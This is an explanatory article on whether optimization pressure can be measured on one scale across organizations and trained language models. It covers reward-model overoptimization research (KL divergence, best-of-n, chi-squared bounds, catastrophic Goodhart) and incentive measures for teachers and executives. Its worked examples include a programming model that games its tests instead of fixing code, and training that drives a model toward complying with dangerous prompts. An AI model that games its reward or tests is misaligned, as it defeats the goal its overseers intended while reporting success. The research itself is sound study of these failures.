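# Finding a common scale for optimization pressure across organizations and trained models

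## What does optimization pressure mean in an organization and in a trained model?

Optimization pressure is the push that a target, reward or training procedure gives a person, organization or algorithm towards a high score on some measure. Economists and education researchers study it, often under other names, in sales bonuses, exam stakes and school accountability schemes. Machine-learning researchers study it in language models (programs that generate text) trained to earn high marks from an automatic grader. Researchers in both fields commonly find that more pressure brings more gaming, which means raising the score in ways that do little or nothing for the purpose behind it.

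Optimization pressure is measured in different units in organizations and in trained models. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools cheated seriously on standardized tests in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and that the rate responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a digest of that research from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions merit pay of up to $25,000 in California and whole school staffs in other states who had to reapply for their own jobs. For language models, OpenAI reports that it could typically train to around 10 nats (units of information, like bits but with natural logarithms) before the results it cared about began to get worse. Nobody can tell from these two numbers whether $25,000 is more pressure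 than 10 nats, or whether the comparison makes sense.

### Goodhart's law, the proxy and the true goal

Goodhart's law is the standard name for what goes wrong under optimization pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) also discusses the closely related Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts pressures that corrupt it. Goodhart's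 wording refers to pressure and Campbell's relates a dose to a response, but neither provides a unit of measurement.

The measure in these laws is a proxy, a score that someone rewards because it stands for a true goal that is harder to observe. At the American bank Wells Fargo, the proxy was the number of financial products each customer held, with a target of eight, and the true goal was the sound business those products were supposed to reflect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* (key performance indicators) recounts how employees under pressure to hit the target opened millions of accounts that no customer had authorized. The proxy went up while customers, employees and the bank suffered.

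In machine learning, the true goal might be for a model's answers to be helpful and factually accurate. Checking this takes people time and care, so OpenAI trains a second model to predict their judgements and uses the predictions as the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant use one notation for both cases, in which G(*s*) is the value of the true goal in each possible state of the world *s*, and M(*s*) is the value of the proxy. Whoever is in charge can act only on M.

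### How training pushes a model towards a score

The second model in OpenAI's example is a reward model. To build one, researchers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train the model to give the preferred answer a higher score. Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true goal. They took 100,000 of its comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models that served as proxies. This setup lets the experimenter measure the true goal at every level of pressure, which no bank or school can do, although the gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgement.

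The simplest way to push a model towards a high proxy score is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers from the model, scoring each with the reward model and keeping the highest-scoring one. This changes which answers reach the user without changing the model. There is no pressure at n = 1, and the pressure increases with n.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, alters the model. In each step, the model produces a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers a little more likely and low-scoring answers a little less likely. The next step starts from the altered model, so the changes accumulate. Trainers often reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the model moves away from where it started.

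To say how far either method has moved the answers, one needs the baseline distribution, that is, how often each answer came up before anyone applied any pressure. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the two. If p(*x*) is the share of behaviour *x* before and q(*x*) its share after, then

K = Σ q(*x*) ln( q(*x*) / p(*x*) ).

The measure is a weighted average of the logarithm of the factor by which each behaviour has become more or less common. Each behaviour's weight is how common it is now.

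Suppose a programming model games its tests, instead of fixing the code, in 10% of cases before training and 50% afterwards. The shortcut has become five times as common, while honest attempts have fallen from 90% to 50%. So K = 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29, or about 0.51 nats. If training had raised the shortcut rate to 100%, K would be ln 10, about 2.3 nats. A rise from 1% to 5% is also fivefold but gives only 0.04 nats, because nearly all of the behaviour is unchanged. K is not a distance in the strict sense, because it depends on direction, and going from 50% back to 10% gives 0.37 nats.

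This calculation also applies to organizations. If cheating rose from 1% of classrooms to 5% after a district raised the stakes (invented figures), the displacement would be the same 0.04 nats. Jacob and Levitt's estimated rate is not enough to calculate a displacement, because it describes cheating under the incentives at the time and there is no baseline to compare it with.

Even with a baseline, 0.04 nats of classroom cheating could not yet be compared with 10 nats of language-model training, because the KL divergence depends on how finely somebody records the behaviour, and a school inspector ticks a box while a language-model researcher has the probability of every word. If every shortcut in the programming model outscores every honest attempt and no two answers tie, best-of-7 delivers a shortcut whenever at least one of the seven draws contains one, which happens about 52% of the time.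 An observer who records only "shortcut" or "no shortcut" gets 0.56 nats. Over complete answers, the formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 1.09 nats for the same selection, because picking the top score also favours some shortcuts over others. A finer record can raise the KL divergence but never lower it.

### What somebody applies, and how far behaviour moves

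People use "optimization pressure" for two things. An input measure describes what somebody applies, such as the size of a bonus, the stakes of an exam, how long a target has been in force, the number of training steps, or the n in best-of-n. A displacement measure describes how far behaviour has moved from the baseline distribution as a result. KL divergence and a shift in average scores counted in standard deviations are both displacement measures. The same input can produce very different displacements, just as the same force stretches a slack spring further than a stiff one.

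Even in best-of-n, the cleanest case, displacement is far from proportional to input. By the formula above, n = 4 gives 0.64 nats, n = 64 gives 3.2, and reaching 10 takes an n of about 60,000. Between the first figure and the last, the input grows 15,000-fold and the displacement about 16-fold. Best-of-n is also unusual in having a formula. The displacement that a thousand steps of reinforcement learning produce depends on the model, the reward and the algorithm's settings. The displacement from a bonus depends on the employee, and $25,000 may not change how a teacher works if she sees no way to raise her pupils' scores.

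Papers on trained models differ on whether optimization pressure is an input or a displacement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which studies simulated agents in small artificial environments, defines it as λ = e^(−α). In one of the paper's two training methods, α is the weight on a term that rewards the agent for varying its actions. When α is large, the agent behaves almost at random and λ is close to 0. As α shrinks, the proxy reward has more influence on the agent's behavior and λ approaches 1. This λ is an input measure because the experimenter sets it before the agent has done anything. OpenAI instead uses KL divergence, a measure of displacement, for "how much optimization we have done". *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) combines the two. It puts a ceiling K on the KL divergence,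 calls it "optimization effort", and describes K as constraining optimization pressure. K is therefore a limit chosen in advance but expressed in units of displacement. In a firm, its counterpart would be a rule about how far staff may depart from normal practice, which is very different from a bonus.

A bonus corresponds to the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for leaving the baseline. Manheim and Garrabrant model an incentive by adding the regulator's metric to whatever the agent already cared about, and a larger bonus multiplies that added term. The agent still cares about effort, the risk of getting caught and her distaste for cheating, so she moves away from her usual practice only until the extra bonus for going further no longer makes up for the extra effort, risk and distaste. A trainer who subtracts a KL penalty from the reward sets up the same kind of trade-off. A lighter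 penalty lets the model move further from the baseline, but how much further depends on how much it can gain by moving. Matching $25,000 with 10 nats therefore equates the strength of an incentive with a distance moved. It would be better to ask how many nats the $25,000 produced, or what weight on the reward would have moved a model equally far.

The match is limited because a weight on the reward has no meaning until the unit of reward is defined. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Bonuses are also hard to compare in dollars, since the effect of the same bonus depends on the employee's salary. Some training also has no explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues set theirs to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs, where the number of steps controlled the optimization pressure, as the size of a bonus would elsewhere.

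### Borrowing lessons without a scale

Writers still apply conclusions from one field to the other. The MIT Sloan Management Review article offers managers four techniques that engineers use against overfitting, which is when a model does well on its training data but badly on anything new. One is early stopping, in which engineers track the model's errors on separate data and halt training when those errors start to rise, even if the training score is still improving. For companies, the article suggests regularly checking the metric against its purpose. In its example, Intel audited processor clock speed in the late 1990s, found that pushing it further was producing overheated chips and diminishing returns in actual performance, and moved to a broader set of measures. The article also suggests random audits as the counterpart to the noise that engineers inject into training, constraints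 on profit-seeking as the counterpart to penalties on complexity, and simple metrics for firms with little capacity for oversight.

The article draws on the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whose 2022 essay describes a "strong version" of Goodhart's law in which outcomes get worse as efficiency rises. He thinks this happens "almost everywhere". The article also includes the caveat that people have agency and complex motives that algorithms lack. This is fair, but the comparison also lacks a common unit. An engineer stops training at a particular step because the error began to rise there, and nothing converts that step into a number of quarters or a bonus size. Early stopping can be used in a company only because it needs no conversion, since the engineer and the company each track their own true goal and stop when results on it get worse.

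John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose that one mechanism operates in firms, schools, AI, brains and animal signalling. They argue that a pressure towards failure arises whenever rewards or selection depend on a proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that bypass the goal. They also repeat the view of several earlier writers that higher stakes create more pressure. This view can be used to rank pressures within one school system or company, but not to determine whether a publication target at a university exerts more or less pressure than the bounty of one cent per rat tail that colonial Hanoi paid in 1902, which led people to breed rats.

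A common scale would let us compare where overoptimization begins in each setting. Overoptimization is the range in which more pressure still raises the proxy but lowers the true goal. OpenAI's 10 nats could then be compared with a bank's figure. The starting point would still depend on the proxy. Aouad and colleagues derive that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so the true goal should start to fall at different points for a crude sales count and a well-trained reward model, whatever the scale. We could also compare how steeply the true goal falls after that point, but this comparison depends most on the choice of unit, because plotting the same curve against log n instead of n changes its slope.

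Cases also differ in the shape of the curve, which Majka and El-Mhamdi classify by what happens to the true goal as the required proxy score rises. In the strong case, the true goal falls to its minimum. In the weak case, it stays below a ceiling that is lower than its maximum. In the benign case, it reaches its maximum even though the proxy becomes less and less informative about it. Even in simulation, Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward drop from an earlier peak in only 19.3% of their experiments. So a bonus scheme that is still doing good may be one whose benefits will never decline, or it may not have been pushed as far as the models whose true reward fell. Without a common scale, an observer can't use the models to tell which.

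## Do the measures used for trained models agree with one another?

Machine-learning researchers describe optimization pressure with at least four quantities: the n in best-of-n, the number of training steps, the KL divergence from the baseline distribution, and the proxy score. If these rank two models differently by pressure, there is no settled quantity to compare an organization's bonus with. They agree fairly well within a single optimization method but disagree between methods. Much of the evidence for this disagreement comes from the same experiment in which Gao and colleagues fitted overoptimization curves to KL divergence.

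### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The formula for best-of-n follows from ranks alone. Give every answer a percentile u, the share of the baseline model's answers that score no higher on the proxy. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities, taken over the selected answers:

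K = E[ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) ] = ln n + (n − 1) E[ ln u ].

For the best of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives K = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Always drawing from the top 1/n of answers would give ln n. Best-of-n is a little less strict because sometimes none of the n draws comes from the top 1/n, and the second term corrects for this.

| n | K (nats) | d = √K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
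| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

The formula does not depend on the quality of the proxy. A scorer that gave each answer a fixed but arbitrary number would produce the same K as an excellent reward model, but it would not help achieve the true goal.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and once that answer has been drawn, further draws can't improve the result. K therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

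The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the baseline model's most likely answer, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. At n = 1,000, every answer must have a probability far below one in a million. This is plausible for a page of text but false for a yes-or-no question. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), the formula is exact if the scores vary continuously and no two answers share a score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses the formula as an upper bound.

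### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao and colleagues used the formula to calculate the KL divergence for their best-of-n results, and measured it directly for their reinforcement-learning runs. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had from 3 million to 3 billion. In the main experiments, the model being optimized had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. They shifted all scores so that the baseline model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

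As K increased, the gold score rose and then fell under both methods, but the curves had different shapes. With d = √K, the best fits were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets the strength of the eventual decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). β fell smoothly enough as proxy size increased that Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score from the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across all proxy sizes.

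They chose both formulas by trying many candidates, which is normally a reason for doubt, but the best-of-n formula also predicted new data. They settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the gold scores still followed the curve when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. They tested whether fits at low KL extended to higher KL, but the formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably fails near the origin.

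Within one method, K worked well as an axis. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same K. With KL penalties of various sizes added to reinforcement learning, the gold score still depended only on the K the model had reached, so a heavier penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

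KL did not provide a common scale across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to bring it down again. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the baseline model, while the changes from reinforcement learning build on one another, so KL grows much faster (roughly with the square of the number of steps). They conclude that nobody should use KL to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. OpenAI likewise writes that "not all nats are equal". Its figure of 10 nats for reinforcement learning before performance on the true goal declines therefore does not apply even to best-of-n on the same model.

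Gao and colleagues also tried the proxy score as the horizontal axis, since reinforcement learning and best-of-n both try to raise it. The two methods then looked much more alike, but reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a bigger rise in the proxy to reach the same gold score. It later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

At a given K, the runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than the runs without one, but no higher gold scores. If K measures pressure, both kinds of run reached the same gold scores under equal pressure, whereas if the proxy score measures it, the penalized runs needed more pressure to reach those scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, neither measure is better for every comparison, because K puts reinforcement-learning runs with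 different penalties on a common scale, while the proxy score comes closer to doing so for reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

### Why equal KL can mean unequal optimization

K measures all changes in behaviour, including those unrelated to the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a greeting before training and all of them do afterwards, and the reward model ignores greetings. This change adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to K, which is more than best-of-4 sampling adds. Ten independent changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000, without affecting performance on the proxy or the true goal.

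Small changes also add up over an answer, because the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each word. An average shift of 0.02 nats per word comes to 6 nats over 300 words. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters used to produce every word, so some of its extra KL may well come from these small shifts.

K can also understate a change in behaviour. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for something dangerous, and training takes the model from complying once in a thousand times to always complying, K is 6.9 nats on that prompt but only 0.0007 nats averaged over all prompts. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a model add KL without affecting either reward, and that small, well-targeted changes can alter its behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

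Mroueh proves that if the baseline model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with spread σ, K sets a ceiling of σ√(2K) on how much any method can raise the average score. Best-of-n comes close to this ceiling when the scores are normally distributed. Best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03σ against a ceiling of 1.13σ, and best-of-1,000 raises it by about 3.2σ against 3.4σ.

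Tilting multiplies each answer's baseline probability by an exponential function of its score. For any set of scores, it reaches a given average score with the least KL divergence from the baseline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a version of best-of-n in which n is random, and calculates that it needs at most 0.007 nats more than tilting to reach the same average reward. Almost all of the KL in best-of-n therefore goes into raising the proxy, while the share that does so in reinforcement learning is unknown.

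A partial repair would be to take the proxy score that a reinforcement-learning run has reached, find the n at which best-of-n reaches the same score, and report the K for that n. This K would leave out greetings and other irrelevant drift. It would still have the proxy axis's faults, including the higher gold peak under reinforcement learning, and the method would stop working once the run scored higher than best-of-n could reach at any practical n.

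### When almost no KL buys a very high score

The ceiling disappears if extreme scores are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score falls more slowly than any exponential as the score rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with a heavy-tailed baseline, the average score can rise by any amount while K stays as close to zero as one likes.

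The proof moves a small share of answers to extremely high scores. Suppose the share of answers scoring above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. Making such answers 1% of the total raises the average score by about 15 and gives a K of 0.15 nats. If answers scoring above a million instead become one in 100,000 of the total, the average again rises by about 15, but K is only 0.0003 nats. K does not shrink like this when the tail is light. If the share above t is e^(−t), either change raises the average by about 10 and gives a K of about 10 nats.

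Kwa and colleagues then treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true goal is light-tailed, a model can get an enormous proxy score from rare, extreme errors even when K is small. Its true score hardly changes, because a light-tailed quantity cannot move far at small K. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Someone using K to measure pressure could therefore conclude that a model is under no pressure when it is exploiting its proxy about as badly as possible.

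The main reply comes from their own experiments, in which the reward models did not look heavy-tailed. They scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with a reward model called Starling, and the scores were roughly normal. A smaller reward model gave similar results on random text, although Starling's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible text, so they may have missed a more extreme one.

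Training also probably would not find these low-KL solutions, even where they exist. The theorem proves only that they exist, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that K and the reward would both keep growing. A bounded reward rules the problem out but has a drawback, which they illustrate with a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

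Even when errors are light-tailed, K may not be enough to predict where overoptimization begins. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true goal, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true goal rise without limit, with no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues, however, did observe overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors and true quality are not independent, so answers with large errors also tend to be bad, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. If their favoured explanation is right, where the true goal starts to fall depends on how the errors relate to quality, which K does not measure.

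### Chi-squared divergence as a replacement

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. In the notation of the KL formula, with p for the shares before and q for the shares after, it is

χ² = Σ q(*x*) ( q(*x*)/p(*x*) − 1 ).

Unlike KL, chi-squared doesn't take a logarithm, so a behaviour that has become a thousand times as common counts as 6.9 in KL and 999 in chi-squared, before weighting by how common the behaviour now is.

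For best-of-n, both measures rise with n, so they always agree on which of two selections is stronger and differ only in how far apart they place them. Mroueh gives the chi-squared value as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 for large n. This value is 1.3 at n = 4, 31 at n = 64 and 30,000 at n = 60,000.

For other changes in behaviour, the measures can even disagree about which model has changed more. The programming model whose shortcut rate rose from 10% to 50% has a K of 0.51 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1.8. If a second model takes a much rarer shortcut, whose rate rises from 0.01% to 2%, its K is 0.09 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 4.0. The first model has then moved about six times as far as the second by KL, but less than half as far by chi-squared.

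Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared because they can prove something with it. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the baseline behaviour. With both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have improved on the baseline. If the proxy scores are normally distributed and r is 0.8, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.44 standard deviations for best-of-4 and at least 0.19 for best-of-16, but no gain for best-of-64. The bound is cautious, because if the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, best-of-64 would raise the true reward by about 1.9 standard deviations, and the gain would keep growing with n. So the chi-squared value shows how far one can optimize with a guaranteed gain, which may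 be well short of the point where the true reward starts to decline.

The chi-squared divergence also deals with the heavy-tail problem, provided that the variance of the scores is finite. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, moving from the first manoeuvre to the second cuts K from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 100 million. This sensitivity to rare behaviours also makes the chi-squared divergence hard to measure, because its value can depend almost entirely on behaviours too rare to appear in any sample of the baseline.

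In training experiments, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was modest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models with each penalty, using the best penalty weight for each. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the baseline and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference of 0.13 is weak evidence that the choice of divergence matters for language models.

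The choice of which behaviour to compare with the baseline mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared divergence. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Penalizing divergence in the doses chosen at each glucose level did not improve on the baseline's true reward of about −73,000 with either measure. A policy can give slightly less insulin each time and, over many steps, leave the patient at glucose levels that the baseline hardly ever produced. Penalizing divergence in how often each combination of glucose level and dose occurred raised the true reward to about −49,000 with KL and −48,000 with chi-squared. In a pandemic simulator, the best result came from applying KL to the states that the policy reached. Comparing choices is equivalent to comparing outcomes for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but not for an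 employee whose small decisions accumulate over a year.

### Training without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model, so they lack the usual proxy score to use as an axis. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It adjusts the model so that, relative to the baseline, the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. A setting called β, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves, controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point.

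Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven settings of β. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, instead of using a gold reward model. This win rate rose and then fell as K increased. In many runs with loose limits on K, it peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then declined while K kept rising.

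The same β produced different values of K. The smallest model moved much further from its baseline than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO generally produced lower K than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. So in these methods, β is an input measure whose effect depends on the model and the algorithm.

Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in K. They also report that a quadratic in d, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL divergence grows, but they don't show which formula describes the curve. So they don't establish that one law covers very different methods, or that a nat of KL divergence from DPO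 has the same effect as a nat from any other method.

### Comparisons since 2025

More recent work still uses KL and mostly compares closely related methods. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. A temperature setting adjusts the choice from purely random to ordinary best-of-n, so the same n can produce any KL from zero to that of ordinary best-of-n. They find that softening the choice reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. Even n is therefore an incomplete measure of pressure unless one also states how strictly the selection follows the scores.

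Aouad and colleagues come closest to a positive result. They propose a law in which the true reward grows with √K until the preference data run out, and report that it fits both best-of-n and tilting, with R² between 97% and 99%. Both procedures reweight answers that the baseline model already gives, and in theory they should use KL almost equally efficiently. The agreement supports using K to compare procedures within this family, but it does not explain the discrepancy that Gao and colleagues found with reinforcement learning.

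In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) track their models by training step and by Elo rating, a score calculated from head-to-head results, as in chess. They trained story-writing models with an online form of DPO, in which a language model judges new pairs of stories throughout training. A larger, 32-billion-parameter judge serves as the gold evaluator. They warn that ratings from different evaluators are "not one shared numerical scale". The proxy axis worked for Gao and colleagues partly because best-of-n and reinforcement learning used the same reward model. When the judges differ, equal proxy ratings may not mean equal pressure.

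Comparing models at the same number of training steps was no more reliable. One model, trained with a trained judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, peaked at a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. Another, which used an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, had a lower peak but was at 542 at step 460. The off-the-shelf judge therefore looks better at that step, although the trained judge produced the higher peak. The gold evaluator is itself a trained model that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, so its ratings are only a rough guide to the quality of the writing.

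Researchers can therefore use K to compare runs of one method from the same baseline, and the proxy score to compare different methods against the same reward model. But no one has shown that any of the four quantities keeps its meaning when both the method and the proxy change, as they do in any comparison between a language model and a sales team.

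## Do the measures used for organizations agree with one another?

Organizations have no agreed scale that a trained model could be matched to. Researchers in at least two fields have tried to build one. Economists wanted to compare the incentives of chief executives at companies of very different sizes, and education researchers wanted to compare how strongly US states use tests to put pressure on schools. In both fields, competing measures rank the same cases differently.

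### Three ways to measure an executive's incentives

Most of a chief executive's incentive usually comes from shares and options she already holds, so the score she is rewarded on is the value of the firm. In 1990, the economists Jensen and Murphy calculated that an executive's wealth falls by $3.25 when shareholders lose $1,000, which they considered too little to fit the standard theory of incentives. This dollar–dollar measure is the fraction of the firm that the executive owns, after converting her options into an equivalent number of shares.

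Other economists prefer a dollar–percent measure, the number of dollars a CEO gains when the firm's value rises by 1%. A third group uses a percent–percent measure, the percentage by which her pay rises when the firm's value rises by 1%. *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium* (Edmans, Gabaix and Landier, 2008) adapts the percent–percent measure to include shares and options from earlier years. It divides the dollar change in her wealth for a 1% change in firm value by her annual pay.

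The choice of measure matters when firms differ in size. The large firm in the table has the median value and pay among the 500 largest US firms in 1999, and its executive has the median incentive by Edmans and colleagues' measure. The small firm is hypothetical.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm value | $19 billion | $1 billion |
| Executive's annual pay | $6.2 million | $2 million |
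| Executive's shares | $56 million | $18 million |
| Gain per $1,000 of firm value | $2.95 | $18 |
| Gain per 1% of firm value | $560,000 | $180,000 |
| Gain per 1%, as a share of annual pay | 9% | 9% |

The small-firm executive has six times the incentive of the large-firm executive by the dollar–dollar measure, but only a third of it by the dollar–percent measure. If the dollar–percent measure is divided by annual pay, the two executives have equal incentives.

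Real executives show the same dependence on size. In 1999, the median gain per $1,000 was $2.63 among the 500 largest firms but $8.79 across the whole database from which Edmans and colleagues drew them. By Jensen and Murphy's measure, then, executives at the largest firms have the weakest incentives to look after shareholders' money. Some scholars blamed weak governance at large firms. If they are right, poor incentives could be costing shareholders billions of dollars a year. Edmans and colleagues think well-run firms would produce the same pattern.

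### Why dividing by pay might remove firm size

Their argument starts from what an executive gives up by working. Suppose she can shirk, or pursue a pet project, in a way that costs the firm a fraction e of its value. If her shares are worth V, she loses eV. She also gains something, such as free time or the pleasure of the project. Edmans and colleagues assume that this gain is worth more to her the more she earns, and put it at h × e × w, where w is her annual pay and h is the same for every executive. She does what shareholders want if

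eV ≥ h e w, that is, V/w ≥ h.

Firm value does not appear in this condition, so the executive needs shares worth at least h times her annual pay whatever the size of her firm. Edmans and colleagues recommend this ratio of share value to annual pay, V/w, as the measure. For the median large-firm executive it is about 9. If she lets the firm lose 10% of its value, she loses nine-tenths of a year's pay, so she should resist any temptation worth less than that to her.

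The condition also predicts how the other two measures vary with size. Executive pay rises roughly with the cube root of firm value, so an executive whose firm is eight times as large earns about twice as much. She then needs shares worth twice as much, which amount to only a quarter of the percentage stake. By this reasoning, a small ownership stake at a large firm does not indicate a weak incentive.

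To test these predictions, Edmans and colleagues used 7,402 yearly observations of executives at the 500 largest firms between 1992 and 2006. They estimated that when firm value is 1% higher, the dollar–dollar measure is 0.61% lower (0.67% was predicted) and the dollar–percent measure is 0.39% higher (0.33% was predicted). Their own measure, which is divided by pay, is 0.005% lower (no change was predicted). At a firm ten times as large, the dollar–dollar measure is therefore about three-quarters lower, the dollar–percent measure is about two and a half times as high, and their own measure is about 1% lower. The standard error on the estimate for their own measure is 0.054 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a difference of around a quarter in either direction at the larger firm. An earlier version of the paper, *A Calibratable Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium*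 (2007), gave a figure of 0.58% lower for the dollar–dollar measure.

Only two of these three successful predictions are independent. The dollar–dollar measure is the dollar–percent measure divided by firm value, so their estimates must differ by exactly 1. The regressions show that shareholdings and pay both rise with firm size at almost the same rate.

This finding describes how firms pay people. It implies that executives with the same V/w are under the same pressure only if one also accepts the theory, because the regressions don't measure how hard anybody worked. Even if boards at large firms were too weak to set proper incentives, they could still have handed out shares in proportion to pay.

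The theory's central assumption is that the value of free time or a pet project grows in proportion to pay. Edmans and colleagues defend it by noting that leisure per person stayed roughly constant after the Second World War while real wages rose, as one would expect if people value leisure more when they earn more. If the value were a fixed dollar amount, a highly paid executive would need a smaller V/w to resist the same temptation, and two executives with equal V/w but different pay would be under unequal pressure. Edmans and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the required V/w is independent of pay only under the proportional assumption.

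Their fuller version covers several years and lets the value of shirking grow with wealth instead of pay. Dividing by pay then works only if the ratio of wealth to pay is the same at small and large firms. They find that it is, but their wealth data come mostly from executives' holdings in their own firms and leave out their houses and other investments.

### The right measure depends on the temptation

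Another assumption is that the executive's choices change firm value by a percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount. This is plausible for a change of strategy, which affects the whole company, but not for an unnecessary corporate jet, which costs the same $20 million at a firm of any size. For the two executives in the table, the resulting fall in the share price would cost the one at the large firm about $59,000, or 1% of a year's pay, and the one at the small firm $360,000, or 18%. The small-firm executive therefore has a much stronger incentive to do without the jet, even though both have the same incentive to choose a good strategy.

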